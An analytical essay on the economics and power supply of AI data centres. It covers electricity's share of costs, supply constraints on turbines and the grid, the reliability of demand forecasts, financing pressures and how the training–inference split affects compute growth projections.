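The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, so electricity makes up 7% of the total. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total by 7%. Electricity's share changes with the assumptions as follows.

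| Assumption | Total cost per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's standard case | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Computing equipment lasts 3 years | $13 billion | 5% |
| Computing equipment lasts 7 years | $7 billion | 8% |
| Electricity at 15 cents, site always at full load | $9.2 billion | 14% |

The last row uses a $1.3 billion electricity bill from the analyst Rasgon, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Even in that case, a company that can pay for the rest of the site can probably pay double for its power.

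Fist estimates that chips make up about 80% of the cost of owning a data centre over five or six years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts computing hardware at $30 billion of the $44 billion construction cost per gigawatt, or 68%. Hardware's share of the cost of ownership is higher because chips wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do. In Epoch AI's cost model, each dollar of computing hardware costs 24 cents a year and each dollar of building costs 13 cents. At those rates, the hardware costs $7.2 billion a year and the rest of the site $1.8 billion. With electricity included, hardware makes up about 75% of the total, close to Fist's estimate.

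Idle chips cost far more than expensive electricity. A finished site without power still costs nearly $8 billion a year, or about $660 million a month. One month of that exceeds a year's electricity bill, so the owner could pay double for power all year and still save money if the site opened a month sooner. This explains why xAI rented costly generators in Memphis. A company that expects a delay can avoid some of the loss by ordering its chips later.

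Electricity's share of the total could grow, because chips are getting cheaper per calculation faster than they are becoming energy-efficient. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the cost of power to double relative to the cost of chips by 2030, but the gap between the two trends has since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that computing speed per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, while Epoch AI puts the yearly gain in energy efficiency at roughly 40%. A dollar's worth of chips therefore needs about 6% more power each year, which would raise electricity from 7% of the total to about 9% in five years. The share may change even less with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate by the manufacturer Foxconn that implies about $32 billion per gigawatt for the racks, slightly more than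 Epoch AI's $30 billion for current hardware.

The same reasoning doesn't apply directly to chips, because they are most of the cost. Doubling their price would raise the total by about three-quarters, and many buyers would drop out. The reasoning works better for the factories that make them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for three years of TSMC's capital spending. Nvidia used only about a fifth of TSMC's capacity to earn that money. Chip buyers could clearly afford more factories, yet TSMC still turned down Nvidia's request for capacity in 2026.

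### How large a training run the inputs would allow

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the computing power used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four inputs, it estimated the supply in 2030 and how much of it a single developer could use in one run, then converted that amount into FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated how much power a single training run could have by 2030. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring them to about 90 GW by 2030. Epoch AI set aside 60 GW for email, video and other ordinary uses, which left 30 GW for AI. It assumed that the largest company would get a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which would then have about 8 GW.

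| Input | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power spread over many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time for steps that must follow one another | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its power forecast was deliberately cautious because it relied on existing projections from utilities and outside analysts and left out any special effort by AI companies to build more capacity.

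Power for AI has since grown much faster than the 2024 analysis projected. The analysis started from 3 GW of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023 and projected growth of 47% a year, which gives about 6.5 GW for the end of 2025. By then the world had about 30 GW. If half of it was in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes in later work, American capacity was about 15 GW. That figure includes cooling and the projection probably doesn't, but even after allowing for this, actual capacity was nearly twice the projection. The record for power at a single AI data centre has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and developers can now build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. This growth is the best evidence so far that supply responds when buyers are willing to pay.

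Training runs haven't kept pace with the power supply. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from now. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used much less compute than Grok 4, at no more than 10^26 FLOP each (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

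Developers seem to have had reasons other than scarcity for holding back on training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the growth of earlier GPT models, but it broke with that trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI was disappointed by its very large GPT-4.5 because a smaller Anthropic model was better at coding. The 2024 analysis estimated how much compute the inputs would allow, and included the caveat that developers might not choose to spend so much.

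The analysis is also a poor guide to the supply of tokens, because it was designed to estimate the size of single training runs. It included inference only by subtracting it from the compute available for training. Epoch AI now thinks that training, experiments and inference each take roughly a third of AI's power. The largest developers also have smaller shares of the world's AI compute than the analysis assumed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

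These changes greatly increase the total AI capacity needed to support a run of a given size. If the largest developer has 15% of all AI power and gives a third of it to one run, that run gets 5% of the total, compared with 26% in the 2024 analysis. An 8 GW run would then require 160 GW of AI capacity instead of 30 GW. In a later forecast, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute project that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030 and consider more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible, but they don't model whether suppliers could provide that much.

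### Lead times and cautious suppliers

The main objection to this argument is that supply takes years to expand, even when buyers offer more money. Higher prices can't raise turbine output beyond what existing factories can make until new ones are built. A new American transmission line takes about ten years, and a transformer can take up to two years to arrive. The median wait to connect a power plant has grown from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*.

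The earlier formula for rising prices can express this disagreement. It assumed that supply grows at a fixed rate whatever the price. Let s be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply rises when the price goes up 1%, and let gS now be the growth of supply at an unchanged price. The price must then multiply each year by

(gD / gS)^(1/(e + s))

With demand growing 10-fold a year, supply 3.5-fold and e at 1, the price rises 2.9-fold a year if supply can't respond to higher prices (s = 0), 1.7-fold if s is 1 and 1.3-fold if s is 3. Optimists believe s is large, while their critics believe it stays close to zero for the several years it takes to build factories and power lines, and that these are the years that matter to AI companies.

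Suppliers may also choose not to expand. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, turbine makers such as GE and Siemens added a lot of capacity in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to rise sharply. Demand then collapsed, leaving them with so many unused factories that some nearly went bankrupt. Makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear earn low margins and spread the cost of a factory over decades. At their usual prices, a new factory pays off only if AI demand lasts another 10 to 30 years.

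AI companies can take on some of that risk by paying more or paying early. Suppose the cost of the factory makes up a tenth of a turbine's price when the owner spreads it over 20 years of sales. An owner who counts on only four years of orders must recover five times as much from each turbine, which raises the price by 40%. Dwarkesh Podcast puts turbine sales at about $1 billion per gigawatt, so the increase would be about $0.4 billion per gigawatt, or less than 1% of the cost of a $44 billion site. If AI companies paid double for 100 GW of turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of capital spending by the three largest makers at current rates.

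Turbine makers have responded to demand in 2026, though slowly. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production and that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the American market. GE Vernova's order book nearly doubled in a year, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026). Advance orders make factories less risky to build, but new customers face a long wait. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by July the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

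Buyers who can't wait that long can turn to smaller gas turbines, some of them based on jet engines. These can go from order to operation in 18 to 24 months, compared with 36 to 48 for a large efficient plant. Some cost over 50% more to build, but the earlier calculations suggest AI companies can afford that. The factories that make them also have limited capacity, so smaller turbines can shorten the wait for only some buyers.

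Construction workers are another limit. The 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, employs more than 5,000 people. At that rate, developers would need about 417,000 workers to build 100 GW all at once, or about 210,000 at a time if they spread the work evenly over four years and each site took two years. The United States has 8 million construction workers but only 800,000 electricians. High wages can draw electricians from other projects within months, but training new ones takes longer.

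Prepayment also requires buyers with spare cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing and outside investors, who may be less patient than the companies. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's expansion, however, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

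Paying extra shortens delays most for equipment that companies make in factories and sell to whoever pays, and much less for a transmission line that needs permission from many landowners. Epoch AI's forecast of delays lasting months is therefore plausible for a developer that can choose its location and pay extra for small turbines, but too optimistic for one that needs a large grid connection in Northern Virginia.

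## The case that demand forecasts are too high

Turbine makers fear building factories for orders that stop a few years later. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, thinks the whole American power industry faces the same risk. He warns of an electricity bubble, in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on plants and power lines for data centres that never open or can't pay their bills.

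Any forecast of AI's electricity use multiplies uncertain estimates of how much people will use AI, how much computation each use will need and how much energy that computation will take. If all three are too high by a factor of two, the total is too high by a factor of eight. Lovins cites forecasts for the world's data centres in 2030 that differ sevenfold.

Overestimating demand is expensive because a gas or nuclear plant takes 20 to 30 years to earn back its cost. Lovins thinks the energy needed per AI answer may fall by about 75% a year. At that rate, AI use would have to quadruple every year to keep the plant's sales level.

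He saw little sign of a national boom in American electricity figures. Grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose 2% in 2024, when data centres' share rose from 4.4% to 4.5%. In Northern Virginia, meanwhile, data centres had contracts for another 40 GW, about eight times what they were using.

### The internet forecast of 1999

Lovins had been through a similar dispute before. In May 1999 Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes the central passage. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of American electricity, and that other computers and chip-making brought the total to 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to need half the grid's electricity within a decade. Lovins and Mills argued over the numbers by email, in *Exchanges between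 Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999).

Jonathan Koomey, who led an energy forecasting group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, checked Mills's estimate. It relied on rough approximation, a method Mills compared to estimating a stadium crowd from the hot dogs and soft drinks. Koomey's group counted the machines of each type and multiplied by their measured power and hours of use. Mills assumed that a personal computer and its monitor drew 1,000 watts, but Berkeley Lab (2001) reported a measured 135 watts. Correcting such errors cut Mills's estimate for the internet about eightfold, to roughly 1% of American electricity. All office and network equipment used about 2%, or 3% including telephone exchanges and manufacturing.

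*Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) notes that growth in national electricity sales slowed as the internet spread, from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% afterwards. Growth should have sped up if the internet had been using as much power as claimed. In 2010, when computing was supposed to need half the grid's electricity, data centres used about 2% of American electricity and 1.3% of the world's, according to later work by Koomey reported by Trellis.

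Lovins blames the 1999 claim for hundreds of unneeded power plants. Power companies did overbuild, but they had other reasons to build. An Oil & Gas Journal article from the time describes soaring summer prices and a national margin of spare capacity less than half its 1982 level. It also reports that the investment firm Raymond James had counted about 160 GW of gas plants announced for 1999 to 2003.

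Huber and Mills's mistake is a good reason to distrust striking numbers, but it is weaker evidence that AI forecasts are too high. They were wrong about how much electricity computers were already using, which anyone could check with a power meter. Today's forecasters disagree mostly about the future, and their numbers are less extreme. For example, EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, forecasts that data centres could use more than 9% of American electricity by 2030, according to Latitude Media.

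Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then barely grew from 2010 to 2018 as the industry became more efficient, according to *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025). Growth has since picked up. Koomey acknowledges in *New report out today* (2026) that data centres' share of American electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023, but he still warns regulators that people have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades.

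### How one data centre becomes ten requests

Utilities have often overestimated demand. Koomey, Schmidt and Das compared the forecasts of 14 American utilities and grid operators with what they later generated. Together, these companies cover about three-quarters of the country's generation. Their output rose slowly from 2009 to 2023, and their forecasts were typically too high. In 2023 they sharply raised their forecasts to 26% growth over ten years, and Georgia Power expected 75%. Nvidia paid for the study and has an interest in calming fears about electricity, but the comparison uses the utilities' own filings with the federal regulator.

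AI has added a new source of error in demand forecasts. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth*, Arne Olson of the consultancy E3 explains that a developer can't look up where the grid has room for a 500 MW data centre. It has to ask a utility, which then carries out a long study, so the developer asks several utilities at once. Olson says a developer might file ten requests for every one or two data centres it intends to build. His colleague Shana Ramirez adds that newcomers who have never built a data centre also file requests, sometimes in places where they don't want to build.

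Each utility sees only the requests it receives, and there is no public national register that would reveal duplicates. Utilities also prefer to forecast too high, because they would rather spend money on building too early than risk blackouts by building too late. London Economics International (2025) also concluded that developers' business practices lead to over-forecasting. Levy (2025) reported that by November 2025, lawmakers and regulators were asking whether they could trust the utilities' forecasts.

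The best documented case is in Texas, where the grid operator, ERCOT, reviewed large customers that were due to connect between 2022 and 2024. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty* reports that these customers were about 220 days late on average, and that the data centres among them reached only about 50% of the load they had requested. Operators fill data centres gradually, so some of the remaining load may still arrive. ERCOT now discounts new requests to account for delays and lower-than-requested load, and its adjusted forecast for 2030 includes only 37% of the load customers have requested.

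In Ohio, the utility AEP had requests for 30 GW of power, nearly three times its usual peak demand. State regulators then required developers to pay non-refundable study fees, show that they could afford their projects and accept exit fees. Developers signed contracts for 5.6 GW, or 19% of what they had requested. Georgia Power's list of possible projects passed 68 GW in May 2026, four times the highest demand it has ever served, and more than 60 GW had no binding commitment.

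These discounts multiply. Suppose developers have requested 100 GW for data centres in a region. If they intend to build only one or two in ten, the requests for those sites total about 10 to 20 GW. If those sites then use half of what was requested, the grid has to supply 5 to 10 GW.

Even so, the remaining demand can be very large. AEP Ohio had 12.2 GW under contract before the new rules and now has 17.8 GW. If those customers use only half of it, as in Texas, they will still add almost 9 GW to a system with a peak of 10.5 GW. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that utilities across the country may be overstating data centre demand by as much as 40%, Canary Media reports. Even an error that large would leave most of the expected growth in place.

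Late projects are harder to interpret than duplicate ones. RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis, which found that more than 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. Some of those projects were probably never serious, but others may be waiting for transformers or a grid connection, and the figures do not separate the two.

### What present revenue implies about power

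The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *AI Electricity use*, avoids the utilities' forecasts altogether and starts from OpenAI's accounts. Serving its customers cost the company about $8 billion in 2025. He assumes that a quarter of this went on electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour:

0.25 × $8 billion / $0.10 = 20 billion kWh, or 20 TWh

That is about 0.5% of American electricity, which he doubles to 1% to include the rest of the country's generative AI. If use then grows 15% a year, a rate he takes from the US Energy Information Administration, AI's share would reach 2% by 2030. A few large power stations could supply the increase.

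The 20 TWh estimate is probably too high for OpenAI. With the 7% electricity share and 8.34-cent price from Epoch AI's cost model, the same calculation gives about 7 TWh. OpenAI's own capacity figures support the lower estimate. Its computing equipment averaged about 1.25 GW of capacity during 2025, so it could have used at most 11 TWh before cooling, and about half of that went to research and training.

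Quiggin's estimate is probably too low for the industry as a whole. He leaves out training because he regards it as spending on expansion, and doubling OpenAI's figure isn't enough to cover companies as large as Google and Meta. AI data centres probably used around 2% of American electricity in 2025, twice his estimate. The growth rate matters even more. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and five years at that rate would multiply it by 7.6 instead of two.

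Quiggin asks how much AI companies would have to sell to justify their share prices. A company worth $1 trillion at 30 times earnings needs about $30 billion of profit a year. At a 30% profit margin, that takes $100 billion of revenue and $70 billion of costs, and those costs are roughly ten times what OpenAI spends on serving customers. For all the AI companies together, he estimates about 50 times OpenAI's spending, and calculates that they would need extra electricity equal to half of what the United States uses. He considers that impossible, so he concludes that the valuations are wrong.

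The electricity part of this argument doesn't hold up. Fifty times $8 billion is $400 billion. If 7% of that goes to electricity at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, it buys about 340 TWh, or about 8% of American electricity demand. Building enough capacity to supply that would be hard, but EPRI's highest forecasts for 2030 are about as large.

His commercial argument is stronger. OpenAI already had 900 million weekly users, so it can't grow much by adding more, and he expects most people to stay with free versions or switch when prices rise. Growth would then have to come from businesses, but he sees no sign that AI is raising their productivity enough to justify huge new spending.

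Revenue has grown faster than this reasoning suggests. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual rate of revenue at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated because it counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, the two companies together had passed the $100 billion in revenue that Quiggin's trillion-dollar company needs. But Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss and heavy computing bills don't suggest that a 30% profit margin is close.

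### Growth that depends on one use

Evans makes a more modest claim, that nobody knows how much AI people will want in a few years. He compares today's forecasts to a five-year broadband market forecast made in 1998, which might have been right about the first year and useless after that. He calls programming, the use behind the crunch of early 2026, "a pretty small field". Nobody yet knows which use will grow next, or how much of the recent surge pays for itself.

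Demand from a single field could soon reach its limit. The top of Epoch AI's range for potential demand from software engineers is 20 times the bottom, and demand growing tenfold a year would go from one to the other in 16 months. After that, it could keep growing at the same pace only if each engineer ran far more agents or other professions took up AI as eagerly. Evans also allows for wider adoption, and thinks a consumer use as successful as programming would overwhelm today's data centres at any price.

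Revenue growth has since slowed at Anthropic, which sells heavily to programmers. Its revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion, Fortune reported in November, citing the company's securities filing. Sustained for a year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue 35-fold, compared with 4.7-fold at the third-quarter rate. A forecast that assumed the second-quarter rate would continue for one more quarter would have put third-quarter revenue at about $28 billion, two-thirds above the actual figure.

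If demand for tokens slowed as much, a shortage would come much later. In the earlier example with demand at 30% of capacity, the shortage would arrive in about four years instead of 14 months if demand grew 4.7-fold rather than tenfold.

However, revenue growth can slow while token use keeps rising, because prices are falling. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to sell more, since it was still paying for expensive short-term computing capacity in the third quarter. Growth of 47% in three months is also very fast for a company of that size, and its revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

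Part of Anthropic's spring growth came from overtaking OpenAI, so the two companies' combined revenue is a better guide to demand. You and Bye report that it tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion a year. It nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took around four months to double again. They say coding agents may have caused a temporary burst, as ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, then threefold in 2024. They also calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

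### Paying for growth

Demand for chips and power could also fall short of forecasts because investors stop paying for them, even if users want more. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, based on capital spending growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. Changing the starting date of the trends moves the projected crossover by a quarter either way, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending had already overtaken cash flow by the second quarter.

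The gap would widen quickly if both trends continued. Starting from $750 billion a year, roughly what the companies expected to spend in 2026, the two growth rates give:

| Time after the crossing | Capital spending per year | Operating cash flow per year | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the crossing | $750 billion | $750 billion | none |
| One year | $1,275 billion | $920 billion | about $350 billion |
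| Two years | $2,170 billion | $1,130 billion | about $1,000 billion |

On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle was already spending more than its cash flow by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft would not until the second half of 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. All five companies are still profitable and can borrow, spend their savings or sell shares.

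Financial analysts already expect slower growth. According to The Next Web, they forecast that the five companies' yearly spending will rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027. Spending was about $400 billion in 2025, so that implies roughly $930 billion in 2027, less than 30% above the 2026 forecast.

AI developers depend even more on outside financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers are planning projects that cost far more than their profits and perhaps more than they could raise themselves. Long contracts help explain why Epoch AI still didn't expect financing to hold Anthropic back soon. Anthropic promises to pay over many years, and its suppliers raise the money to build now. The study dates from August, before Anthropic reported slower growth. The company's November filing listed about $895 billion of future spending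 commitments, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If sales disappoint, suppliers and their lenders will share the losses and may refuse the next contract.

Rapid growth in use wouldn't necessarily protect investors. Evans points out that mobile data traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years and that the industry now earns about $1 trillion a year, yet the operators' share prices have stayed flat because other companies captured the profits. AI investors expecting the same result might stop paying for new data centres while use was still rising. The IEA also expects the growth of data centres to depend on sentiment in financial markets, since the companies can no longer pay for it all themselves.

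The leading AI developers have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a growing share of the total, which Epoch AI expects to become harder within a few years. Their growth would then slow towards the world's rate unless total construction sped up, and the industry is already spending close to $1 trillion a year.

### How recent forecasts have turned out

Data centres' electricity use has so far grown about as fast as the more careful forecasters expected. It grew 17% in 2025, in line with the detailed projection the IEA published that April. Epoch AI's 2024 projection for American AI capacity was much too low.

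Lovins's own forecast has also been too low so far. In 2025 he thought data centres could plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in American electricity use for the rest of the decade. They contributed around half of it that year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Total use grew 2%, so data centres raised it by about 1%. Lovins's figures for 2024 imply a rise of only about 0.2% from data centres that year.

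A share of growth is a poor measure of demand because it also depends on how much other uses grow. Koomey, Schmidt and Das also arrive at a quarter, but by combining EPRI's highest forecast for data centres with rapid growth in electric cars and heating. Data centres could therefore account for a quarter of the growth and still need as much power as in EPRI's highest forecast.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
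|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Digital economy uses half of US electricity within a decade | Data centres used about 2% in 2010 |
| US utilities, 2009 to 2022 | Faster growth in generation | Slow growth to 2023 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | About 6.5 GW of AI capacity in North America by the end of 2025 | Nearly double, after allowing for cooling |
| IEA, April 2025 | Growth in data centre electricity use in 2025 | 17%, in line with the projection |
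| Lovins, May 2025 | Data centres cause about a quarter of US electricity growth this decade | About half in 2025 |
| Financial analysts, January 2026 | $485 billion of AI capital spending in 2026 | Forecast raised to about $730 billion by July |

Utilities' forecasts are the most likely to be too high because they rely on requests for power that cost developers little to make. The sceptics are less convincing when they suggest that AI's electricity use is small or barely growing.

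The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to grow more slowly after 2025. It projects that they will use three times as much in 2030 as in 2025, which is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA thinks shortages of chips and electrical equipment make faster growth less likely before 2030, so its projection isn't purely a forecast of weaker demand.

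## How the shift from training to inference changes the projections

A forecast with a single growth rate for AI compute combines two kinds of work that grow for different reasons. Developers do more research and training when they can raise the money for it, and they run more inference when people use their models more. If inference grows faster, total compute growth speeds up as inference's share rises. The size of this effect depends partly on inference's current share, estimates of which range from under a third to 90%.

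### Why estimates of the split disagree

The best evidence on a single developer is for OpenAI. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $2 billion, or 29% of the total, on inference, according to an Epoch AI estimate summarised by Longterm Wiki. For 2025, Epoch AI found the roughly even split mentioned earlier.

Estimates for the whole industry differ much more. The consulting firm Deloitte puts inference at a third of all AI compute in 2023, half in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026. But a SemiAnalysis analyst said in a January interview that training still used most of AI's power and was growing about as fast as inference, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026). Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, also call inference a minority of AI's computing energy. Hart (2026), in *AI Inference Consumes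 80-90% Energy, Driving Industry Collaboration*, reports a United Nations University estimate of 80% to 90%.

| Reported by | Inference's share | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Longterm Wiki, from Epoch AI | 29% in 2024 | OpenAI's compute spending |
| Epoch AI | about half in 2025 | OpenAI's compute |
| TBPN Digest, from SemiAnalysis | under half in January 2026 | AI's power use |
| Bashir and colleagues | a minority in 2026 | AI's computing energy |
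| Deloitte | two-thirds in 2026 | all AI compute |
| Hart, from the UN University | 80% to 90% | AI's energy use |

Deloitte's figure has weak support. Its endnote leads to a January 2025 World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, a co-founder of SambaNova, which makes inference chips. The shares for 2025 and 2026 were therefore forecasts by someone with an interest in the result. Knight (2026) reports in *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* that Positron, another maker of inference hardware, was still giving the two-thirds figure in November 2026. SemiAnalysis tracks data centres through satellite images, leases and permits, which are good evidence of how much power a site has but much weaker evidence of which jobs its chips are running.

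Much of the disagreement probably comes from what people count as training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in 2024, only 10% of its research compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. At two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12%. The same OpenAI accounts can therefore give two very different answers:

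inference compared with all research and training = 2 / (2 + 5) = 29%

inference compared with final training runs only = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80%

Estimates as high as the UN University's could arise in this way, if they leave out experiments.

OpenAI is also not representative of AI compute use worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that it used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, or serves open models that someone else trained. A cloud company that hosts an open model pays for inference but not for training, so inference's share is probably higher worldwide than at OpenAI.

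Even for OpenAI, inference's share of compute depends on which chips are counted. OpenAI's capacity figures presumably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks that including them would add about 25% to OpenAI's compute, or 50% at most. Those chips are all used for inference, so counting them would raise its share from 50% to 60%, or to 67% at most.

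Training and inference can use equal numbers of chips but different amounts of energy. Chips in a large training run work near their rated power. During inference, they draw 80% to 90% of it while processing a prompt but only 40% to 60% while generating the answer, according to *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026). If the chips were split equally, and training chips averaged 85% of rated power and inference chips 55%, inference would use 39% of the energy. The real gap is probably smaller, because research chips sit idle between experiments and while engineers fix failed jobs. Still, an even split of chips is compatible with SemiAnalysis's view that training uses more power.

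### A projection with two growth rates

An even split is a reasonable starting point for a large developer. If research and training start at R and inference at I, and they grow by the factors gR and gI each year, then

total after t years = R × gR^t + I × gI^t

Suppose research compute triples every year and inference grows fivefold. With today's total set at 1, the projection is as follows.

| Years from now | Research and training | Inference | Total | Inference's share | Total if both tripled |
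|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 63% | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 | 74% | 9 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 62.5 | 76 | 82% | 27 |

After two years the total is 17 times as large instead of nine times. Its yearly growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's share at the time, so it starts at fourfold and climbs towards fivefold. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, as assumed earlier, electric power would rise 8.7-fold in two years instead of 4.6-fold.

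The two-year projection depends more on how fast inference grows than on its disputed starting share, so forecasters should put more effort into estimating the growth rate. If inference starts at one-third of the total instead of half, the projected total falls from 17 to 14, and if it starts at two-thirds, the total rises to 20. With an even split, the total is 11 if inference grows 3.5-fold a year and 55 if it grows tenfold a year.

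OpenAI's record gives some evidence that inference compute is growing faster than training compute. Its spending shares for each year, applied to its capacity at the end of 2024 and 2025, suggest that research compute grew about threefold and inference compute about eightfold. This comparison is rough and covers a single year, and inference started from a low base. If SemiAnalysis is right that training and inference grow equally fast, their shares of compute will stay the same and projections can use a single growth rate.

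OpenAI's plans imply somewhat slower growth than the table shows. Epoch AI reports that the company expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, OpenAI would then have about 12 times as much compute as at the end of 2025, allowing for more efficient chips. If its research compute tripled each year, the rest would be enough for inference compute to grow about fourfold a year.

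The table describes what developers would want, and they may not get it. Epoch AI expects the world's AI compute to roughly triple again in 2026. For a developer whose supply triples each year while its inference grows fivefold, inference alone would fill every chip when

0.5 × 5^t = 3^t, which gives t = ln(2) / ln(5/3) = 1.36 years, or about 16 months

The developer could still serve every customer for the first year without cutting research. Supply would reach 3 and inference 2.5, leaving 0.5 for research, the same as at the start. Research compute is a reserve that a developer can use when customer demand jumps. A shortage may therefore first appear as experiments that never run, while all customers are still served. This fits Friar's comment that OpenAI was giving up projects for lack of compute.

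### Research depends on budgets, inference on use

Research can use almost any number of chips, because a developer can always run another experiment or train a larger model. The SemiAnalysis analyst argued that nobody had yet reached a ceiling on useful compute. Developers also have a reason to keep spending on research, since next year's revenue depends on the next model. But they must pay for that research before the revenue arrives, so the practical limit is how much money investors and existing customers provide.

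Budgets are a better guide to research compute than the size of any one model. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A forecast based on final training runs would have wrongly predicted a fall in research compute.

Unlike training, inference incurs a cost with each request, which a paying customer covers if the price is high enough. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) confirms the approximate total for the half-year and puts revenue for the same period at $16.3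 billion.

To get chips quickly, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, which xAI had been using for its own models. Chips bought for one company's research can evidently end up serving another company's customers, so companies can sometimes meet a surge in use without waiting for new construction.

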